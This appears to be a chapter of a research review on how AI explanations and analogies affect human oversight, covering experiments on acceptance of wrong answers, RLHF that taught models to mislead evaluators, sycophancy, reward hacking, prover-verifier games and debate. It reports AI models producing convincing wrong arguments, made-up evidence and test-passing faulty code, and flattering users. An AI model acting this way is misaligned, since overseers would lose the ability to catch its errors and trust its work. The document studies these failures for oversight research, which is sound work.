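The acceptance gap after the advice was about 2 points, but correct answers still rose from 51% to 63% because the AI was right about most of the pictures. People's confidence rose by about as much when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so a manager could not have used their confidence to find the bad decisions.

(These figures suggest that people kept about 55% of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, more than any group's average in the earlier table. The averages may be lower because they counted people who had no such answer to keep as zero.)

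Participants were initially most confident about a picture of a benign lesion, which 96% of them called malignant. The AI classified it correctly, but only 37% of participants' final answers were correct. An explanation that improved judgement could have helped most here, because people's first impression was confident but wrong.

### What these null results rule out

"No significant difference" can mean that an analogy has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The researchers chose their sample sizes to detect moderate effects, so they could easily have missed small ones. Asking which effects the results exclude is more informative than asking whether a difference was significant.

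In the skin experiment, the group with the analogy scored 0.02 lower on understanding than the group with only the plain sentence. The true difference probably lies between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.06. For correct diagnoses, it probably lies between a loss of about 7 percentage points and a gain of about 1. These analogies therefore probably improved people's final decisions little, if at all, over a plain sentence, though they might have taught people slightly more or slightly less about the features. The experiment was able to detect an effect of wording, since it found that the plain sentence made people more willing to accept correct advice.

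The loan experiment rules out fewer possibilities, because it did not test whether people understood the 75% figure. An analogy may have failed to explain the figure, or may have explained it well to people who already understood it. The second seems more likely. Stating the percentage had not changed how people used the advice, so explaining it had little chance of doing so. The AI's stated accuracy was also 75% throughout, and in earlier research that He and colleagues describe, stated accuracy affected reliance only at 90% or more.

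Neither experiment tested an analogy with several connected parts, such as the desk and the cache or the air-pressure model of a circuit. "As reliable as the weather forecast" compares two rates, and the beak analogy compares the strength of two signs. These results are good evidence against adding a quick comparison to an AI's advice in the hope that people will use it better. They provide much less evidence about analogies that explain how something works and whose parts an overseer could check against the AI's output.

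Later work has not filled that gap. Gaole He, who led the Delft experiments, warns in his dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), that explanations based on analogies may create an illusion of explanatory depth and so lead people to rely too much on AI. The skin experiment offers little support for this. People who read the analogies switched to the AI's answer in 55% of disagreements, the same rate as those who saw only its advice and lower than the 67% for those who read the plain sentence.

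No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retested how analogies affect reliance on AI. Newer studies of other written explanations give no reason to expect a different result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

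Participants in both Delft experiments also had to choose between two answers. Liao observes that people who work with language models can accept part of an output, edit it or just borrow an idea from it. The cache reviewer could approve the change on condition that the AI adds code to refresh old prices, but would first have to notice that this code is missing.

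## AI explanations that make wrong answers convincing

In the Delft experiments, each loan application or skin picture came with one piece of advice, which was either right or wrong. A participant who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have been swayed by the explanation or misled by the picture itself. Other researchers have separated these causes by preparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question and showing each with and without an explanation. None of their experiments singled out analogies, so the results apply to analogies only by inference.

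In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people work on three kinds of task with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

### Right and wrong answers to the same questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with answers from a chatbot. They chose 12 factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. Each of the 308 participants saw eight questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta,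 which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | People with a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points | 47% |
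| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 3 points | 26% |

Explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Acceptance rose about six points more for right answers, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that explanations make people accept more wrong answers, but not that they make people worse at telling right from wrong. Even without explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sound more plausible.

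Sources improved the gap by 16 points, the only clear improvement in judgement. But an overseer who cares about the total number of correct decisions might still want explanations. If Theta were right nine times in ten and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would end up with correct answers 74% of the time with both explanations and sources, 69% with sources alone, and 63% with neither.

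Participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.5 on a seven-point scale when it gave an explanation, whether or not the answer was right. Explanations also raised people's confidence in the wrong answers they had seen, from 4.9 to 5.5. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of people wrote down a question they would like to ask Theta, but an explanation cut this to 28%. An overseer who has no more questions is unlikely to find a mistake that the explanation doesn't reveal.

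### Wrong labels with reasons attached

Participants in that experiment chose between two answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, instead measured how strongly people believed news headlines. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. Half of the labels were wrong. For 300 participants, the AI also gave a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

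For example, the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland" could come with the label "false" and the explanation that Biden had visited only troops in Germany who might later go to Poland. GPT-3 made up that detail, but it sounds carefully checked.

The paper's regression coefficients give these average ratings after participants had seen the label:

| Headline | Right label | Right label, explained | Wrong label | Wrong label, explained |
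|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| Difference | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

With a bare wrong label, people still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones. Once the AI explained the wrong label, they believed the false headlines more. Most of the damage came from the label, which lowered belief in true headlines by a full point, while the explanation took off another quarter of a point. (The paper gives larger figures for the explanation, 0.32 and 0.72, but these are interaction terms that combine several comparisons.)

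Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations weren't necessarily better arguments. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Overconfident people may be easier to mislead, or a convincing explanation may have made people feel knowledgeable, as a familiar comparison can, since participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback.

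Explanations don't always make a wrong label more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a trial in which 610 people rated trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. A wrong label alone raised belief in false trivia from 2.29 to 3.48, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading when little is at stake. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, so the AI's word may have been enough for them. The same could be true of a reviewer who has never worked with a cache.

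Participants in the two trials weren't asked to accept or reject anything, so the results can't be used to calculate an acceptance gap. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, and the researchers kept only its better explanations, so the size of the effect may well be different today.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations didn't help people judge whether an AI's answers were right. They should have helped if people were responding to the reasons in them. Across the main experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that an AI's answers to exam or trivia questions were correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words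 and gave only the answer and how sure the AI was.

People were more confident in an answer the longer its explanation was. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra length raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

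The AI's internal probabilities were much more informative, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers also varied whether the AI said it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and people's confidence closely followed these words. In the cases where the wording matched the AI's internal probability, people were noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the wording then varied with the likelihood of a mistake.

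But participants who answered exam questions themselves did not get more of them right in these cases. They followed the AI 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right even less often than the AI was. They had learned which answers to doubt but not how to find the right ones. An overseer may do better, because they can reject work without knowing how to fix it.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

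Some explanations do reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. In their studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do alone, but over-reliance rose again when the explanations were harder to understand. It also fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for correct answers, which suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice.

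In a simple version of this idea, a person checks an answer when

chance of a mistake × benefit of catching it > effort of checking

Suppose the cache reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake, and that catching it would save an hour of work. Checking is then worth up to six minutes. If reading all the code takes 20 minutes, the reviewer will approve the change without reading it. A note that points to the lines that refresh old prices might cut the time to two minutes, and checking would then be worthwhile. But a note that merely makes the change sound sensible might lower the reviewer's estimated chance of a mistake to 3%. Checking would then be worth less than two minutes, so the reviewer would skip even the two-minute check.

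Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, which is similar to a task that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, people have to say whether a maze has a way out. If the AI just says yes, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. This takes far less time than solving the maze, and it works whether or not the path shows how the AI reached its answer.

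In a review of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone in all five tasks where the explanation let them verify the answer. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they did just as well with the AI's recommendation and confidence score as with an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The standard is also demanding, because an explanation could widen the acceptance gap without making the team better than the AI alone. Even a good explanation may let people check an answer in only one direction. For example, a highlighted path can show that a maze has a way out, but if the path crosses a wall, there may still be another way out.

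The later experiment by Kim and colleagues is a fairer test of Fok and Weld's claim, because Fok and Weld could not have known its results. Links to reliable sources let participants verify Theta's answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, whereas explanations had increased it. Participants who opened a link accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a gap of 19 points. When they had links but opened none, they accepted wrong answers 1 point more often than right ones. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

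Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers also contained contradictions. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil stated that the country had more than two-thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Most people missed or ignored the contradiction, even though the explanation on the screen contained everything they needed to spot the mistake. Those three questions may also have been easier for other reasons, so the contradictions may not explain the lower acceptance rate.

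Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared an explanation directly with the material behind it. They asked 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, to judge whether 20 tricky claims were true. One group saw only the claims. Another read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and a third read ten passages from Wikipedia, the same ones ChatGPT had used. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Because each claim was either true or false, the groups' accuracy shows how often their answers matched ChatGPT's verdict, even if they never saw it:

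| What people saw | Matched ChatGPT when it was right | Matched ChatGPT when it was wrong | Gap | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points | – |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points | 2.5 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages (74% and 73%) and took less than half the time, so an overseer with a long queue of work might reasonably choose the explanations. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had read nothing. The groups were small enough that the difference between the 22-point and 33-point gaps could be due to chance. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused much of the effect.

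Another group saw the passages together with the explanation, and a further group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides. Both groups were less likely to agree with ChatGPT when it was wrong, but neither was more accurate than the group that had read only the passages.

### What a metaphor adds to a message

Persuasion research has compared figurative and literal messages, but these studies did not involve AI and usually did not examine whether the messages were true. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined earlier experiments and found that metaphors changed people's attitudes slightly more than literal wording did, with a correlation of 0.07. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.07 means that a randomly chosen reader of the metaphor would be more persuaded than a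 randomly chosen reader of the literal version about 54% of the time. Effects varied a good deal between studies, and some metaphors made a message less persuasive.

In Sopory and Dillard's result, the correlation rose to 0.42 under the best conditions, when the message had a single metaphor that was new, short and early, and the target (the subject of the message) was familiar. In their summary, He and colleagues stressed a familiar base instead, which would make the desk a good choice. The cache reviewer knows the base, a desk, but not the target, a cache, so 0.42 is a poor guide to how persuasive the desk comparison would be.

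The invented overseer from the first section shows what effects of these sizes could do. Suppose a metaphor made all outputs more persuasive by the same amount, and that a change in attitude carried over fully to decisions:

| Effect of the metaphor | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Average (0.07) | 79% | 45% | 34 points |
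| Best conditions (0.42) | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

An average metaphor would hardly matter for a single decision, although over 1,000 wrong outputs it would let through about 50 more.

Sopory and Dillard also found that metaphors did not make the source seem more competent, so an AI may not gain much authority by using analogies. Their data best fitted the explanation that metaphors help people organise the arguments in a message. If so, metaphors could persuade partly by improving understanding, which would be welcome when the arguments are sound but harmful when they are not.

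### Easier to check or easier to accept

By Fok and Weld's test, the important question about the desk analogy is whether it helps the reviewer verify this particular software change. The comparison describes caches in general, so the AI could attach the same sentence to a change that refreshes old prices and to one that doesn't. Bayes' rule shows why such a sentence should not affect the reviewer's decision:

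odds that the work is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this explanation if the work is right ÷ chance of this explanation if it is wrong)

If the AI would write the same sentence either way, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. For the maze, the fraction is very large, because the AI can't highlight a clear path through a maze that has none. The fraction for Theta's explanations falls in between. All 12 explanations for right answers were free of contradictions, but so were nine of the 12 for wrong answers. A reader who found no contradiction should therefore have raised their estimate of the chance that the answer was right only from 50% to 57% (12 out of 21).

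An analogy may even offer fewer clues than an ordinary explanation. Readers could catch the mistake about Brazil because the explanation contained facts about Brazil. The facts in the desk analogy are about an office, and they remain true however bad the code is. If the AI used the analogy instead of technical details, the reviewer would lose statements that might have contradicted each other or the code. This is an inference from how the two kinds of explanation work, and the experiments described here did not test it.

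Some comparisons pass the test, as "one firearm per person" does for a reader who already knows the size of the population. An analogy about how something works can also suggest what to look for. A reviewer who thinks of the cache as a printed price list has a reason to ask who reprints it when prices change. The analogy makes the right question easier to find, but the reviewer still has to answer it from the code.

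It is less clear whether analogies make answers easier to accept. Research on metaphor points to a small effect in that direction, but in the skin-lesion experiment people were less willing to switch to the AI's answer when an analogy followed the plain sentence.

Explanations may also do more harm by discouraging follow-up questions than by raising acceptance of wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only five points but cut the share of people with a follow-up question by more than half. If the desk analogy satisfied the reviewer in the same way, they might never ask what happens to a cached price when the shop changes it.

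## Training on human approval, and whether critique and debate correct it

An overseer who accepts a wrong answer because its explanation sounds good may cause harm beyond that one decision, since developers use people's verdicts to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is correct, so if raters overrate smooth explanations, it learns to overrate them too.

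### Training that made wrong answers harder to spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models in this way and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

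Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other on users' comparisons of chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, to imitate an evaluator who tries only a few simple cases.

| | Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | Questions, reward from general chat ratings | Programming |
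|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Outputs approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Outputs that were correct | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Mistaken judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

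If the number of correct outputs stayed the same, these figures also reveal which outputs gained the extra approvals. Let x be the rise in wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs, and y the rise in right outputs accepted. Accepting a wrong output adds a mistake and accepting a right one removes a mistake, so for programming:

x + y = 14.3
x − y = 14.4

This gives an x of about 14.4 and a y of about zero, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For the questions, x was 10.8 with the first reward model and 8.4 with the second, while y was −4.8 and 1.0. The acceptance gap therefore shrank in all three cases. Evaluators had not just become more lenient, because then they would have accepted more right outputs too.

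The evaluators spent at least as much time checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). But the outputs had become harder to judge. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed only 27% of the full set of tests, yet it was harder to catch than the untrained model's program for the same problem, which passed 58%.

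When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training on questions cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to roughly a tenth of their length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but had little information about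 whether the argument was correct.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general chat ratings, a newer model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A limit on answer length may also have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

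The critique did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and it retrained the model in only one of the three settings. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check a long text either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper did not mention this choice. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when judges approve answers they cannot check, but not a reliable measure of how much ordinary training misleads people.

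For analogies, the important case is a judge who cannot check the explanation. A rater who compares two explanations of a cache without reading the code is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the passage.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they think the known cases in deployed products came from users' feedback, which differs from the ratings of paid annotators.

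### From approval to misleading analogies

The worry about analogies rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Raters reward explanations that feel clear.
2. A familiar analogy can make an explanation feel clearer without improving understanding.
3. Training makes a model do more of whatever earns a reward.

If all three are true, training on approval may favour smooth analogies, even for wrong answers.

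Developers ask raters to reward clarity. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of ratings from NVIDIA, state that raters should generally prefer answers "that are easier to understand". Correctness is a separate criterion, so a clear but wrong answer should lose marks if the rater notices the mistake. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) searched existing data for the features that best predict which answers people choose. In a dataset Anthropic published, these included educational content, clearly separated sections, and detailed explanations with examples. Neither source tested whether raters understood the answers they preferred.

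*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Fifteen people read three explanations of each of 30 concepts, one in plain terms and two that the researcher had steered towards an analogy by different methods. They preferred one of the steered versions 87% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. They were also scoring the quality of the analogies, which may have led them to favour explanations that had one. The study did not test what they had learned.

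The reading experiments only partly support the second premise, because analogies raised students' expectations for single sentences but not for long texts in the published experiment. In the skin-lesion experiment, most people who always saw the analogies did not find them helpful. So an analogy can create a false feeling of clarity, but a bad one may annoy a rater instead. Training would then reduce clumsy analogies and keep the ones raters like, which may not be the ones whose parts match what they explain.

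Training can spread a figure of speech, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. The company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

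The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, goblins also became more common in answers without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, and OpenAI does not describe the reward as coming from human ratings. The case is therefore evidence that training can reinforce habits nobody meant to reward, but not that human raters cause this.

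To correct the problem, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data and instructed its coding assistant to avoid them. Filtering is practical for goblins because a program can search for the word, but no particular word identifies an analogy as misleading.

For other habits of style, the link to human ratings remains a guess. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of emphatic self-correction, in which a writer rejects one word to insist on another. It identifies RLHF as a suspected cause but describes this as an inference, because the study compared models only with human writers and not with the same models before training.

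### Analogies before and after training

No study appears to have counted the analogies in a model's answers before and after training on approval. Xu's experiment comes closest. It recorded the internal activity of language models when they received requests for analogies and requests for plain explanations, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average activity (analogy) − average activity (plain)

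Adding a multiple of v to a model's activity while it answers a plain question can push it towards an analogy. In one instruction-trained model from Google's Gemma family, this raised an AI judge's score for the quality of the analogy from 2.74 to 3.53 out of 5. Gemma models without instruction training had the same kind of vector, but adding it had hardly any effect. In Alibaba's Qwen models, whose first stage of training already included instructions, adding the vector had some effect even before the later instruction training.

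Models therefore seem to pick up the habit of explaining by analogy from ordinary text, and instruction training makes the habit easier to bring out. But the experiment measured how well a researcher could push a model towards analogies, not how often the model uses them unprompted. It also did not separate the effects of training on approval from those of training on examples of good answers.

Even a rise in analogies would not show that they favour wrong answers. A simple model of the training makes clear what would. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and training finds the best compromise between reward and penalty, then for any given answer:

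new odds of an analogy = old odds × e^(extra reward for the analogy ÷ β)

Suppose a model uses an analogy in 20% of its explanations before training, and β is 0.5. The rewards here are invented:

| | Reward for a plain explanation | Reward with an analogy | Share with an analogy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4.0 | 4.5 | 40% |
| Wrong answer, and raters miss the mistake either way | 4.0 | 4.5 | 40% |
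| Wrong answer, and a plain explanation exposes the mistake | 3.0 | 4.5 | 83% |

If raters cannot see the mistake in either the plain explanation or the analogy, training makes analogies equally common in right and wrong answers. The danger is greatest when the plain explanation would have revealed the mistake, because replacing it with an analogy then raises the model's reward most and removes the sentences that would have helped an overseer. If raters noticed false analogies and marked them down, using one would lower the reward, and training would make them rarer.

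To find out which of these happens, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training, on questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong, and test whether people can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues did this but did not look at analogies.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can verify

One response is to change what earns the reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first showed that rewarding correct answers alone can make solutions harder for people to judge. They trained a model at OpenAI on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions became long and strange, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

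Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then trained in two roles. In its helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions in the next round so that it could learn to reject them.

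Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, people could check them as well as the original model's solutions, although the new ones were correct far more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained for correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

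The paper also tested a reward that the prover earned for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, which is close to pure training on approval. Against the weaker verifiers, this reward could push the prover's accuracy below 20%. Verifiers from later rounds, or with more computing power, were harder to fool.

In principle, the method could also deal with analogies. If the sneaky prover used a smooth comparison to hide a mistake, the verifier would later train on that comparison attached to a wrong answer and learn to give it less weight. The experiment used school mathematics, which offers few chances to hide a mistake this way, and did not test for it. The method also needs problems with known answers. Developers can test whether a cache keeps supplying old prices, so they could use the method for the reviewer's software change, but they have no known answers for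 a medical forecast or a policy proposal.

### Two models on opposite sides

Debate is meant for questions without an answer key. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Its proponents hope that each model will point out the other's mistakes, and that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked exact quotations as verified. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate.

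The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another AI expected a judge to like best. With AI judges, more persuasive advisers, who argued unopposed, led to worse decisions, as expected from the argument about approval training. But more persuasive debaters, who each faced an opponent, led to better decisions, because choosing arguments this way helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

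Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a harder test with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, saw arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. There was no hidden text against which to check quotations.

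| | Stories, with verified quotations | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 60% | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) |
| Correct with one adviser | 78% | 49% |
| Correct with a debate | 88% | 58% |
| Acceptance gap with one adviser | 56 points | −2.5 points |
| Acceptance gap with a debate | 76 points | 15 points |

(The gaps follow from the accuracy figures if right and wrong answers are equally common. A judge who is right 88% of the time accepts a given debater's answer in 88% of cases when it is right and 12% when it is wrong.)

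In the science experiment, the debate group improved by a statistically significant amount (p = .028), and the single-adviser group did not improve. But the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the single-adviser group had 80. With groups of that size, the difference between their final scores, 58% and 49%, could easily be due to chance.

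People's confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the experiments with analogies. Debate judges were correct in 61% of all their decisions and in 74% of those they made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Pooling several judges' votes and giving more weight to the more confident ones raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

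Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model deliberated, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. A developer who replaced human judges with cheaper AI ones could not assume that debate would help them as it helped people.

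Other studies also suggest that the benefits depend on the conditions. According to Carro and colleagues, early experiments in which people read short debates found no improvement, and a 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters can evaluate the answers better than the judge can. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave debaters reference sources to cite, let human judges question the debaters, and reports in its title that debate helped.

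Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a weak judge who has heard a debate gives a better reward than one who has seen only the answer. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 study in which training through debate reduced exploitation of flawed rewards. They describe another in which it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

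### Critiques written by AI

A critique is simpler than a debate, because a second AI just lists what is wrong with the first one's work. The critique can draw an overseer's attention to a mistake, but the overseer then has to judge the critique. *Confirmation bias*, which reports two studies of people overseeing AI, stresses how hard it is to help judges who already have an answer from a system that is usually right.

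A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests how strongly one critique can influence several people. A research paper's original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people who worked from the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. One of the four consulted the paper itself and said the critique could be biased. The critique may have helped the four see the paper's true quality, or it may have led them all to notice the same things. Agreement between overseers who have read the same explanation is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

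In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether there was enough evidence for it, instead of relying on overall scores. An overseer could assess a critique of an analogy the same way. "The comparison is too simple" is true of almost every analogy and gives no reason to reject any of them, while "the database keeps its own copy of the price" is specific and easy to confirm.

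People can also write the critiques themselves with the help of software. In *ExCritique* (2026), participants who examined AI-generated explanations with a visual tool found more problematic ones than participants with a simpler tool, even in a short session. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI-written critiques help people catch errors in another AI's work. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such assistance had not used subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on approval may produce.

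### An opponent for the desk analogy

None of these experiments tested whether an opponent can expose a false analogy. Suppose a second AI has to argue against the software change that adds the cache. It could say that the original price stays in the database and that the change contains no code to refresh the copy. The reviewer can follow this without knowing much about caches, and the first AI has to answer it.

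The opponent could also answer with a better comparison, such as the printed price list. But the price list is no better as evidence than the desk, because the opponent could make the same comparison about a change that does refresh its prices. A reviewer who chose the more appealing comparison would be judging the debaters' writing. If developers trained debaters on these reviewers' verdicts, both sides would have reason to offer more comparisons and fewer facts.

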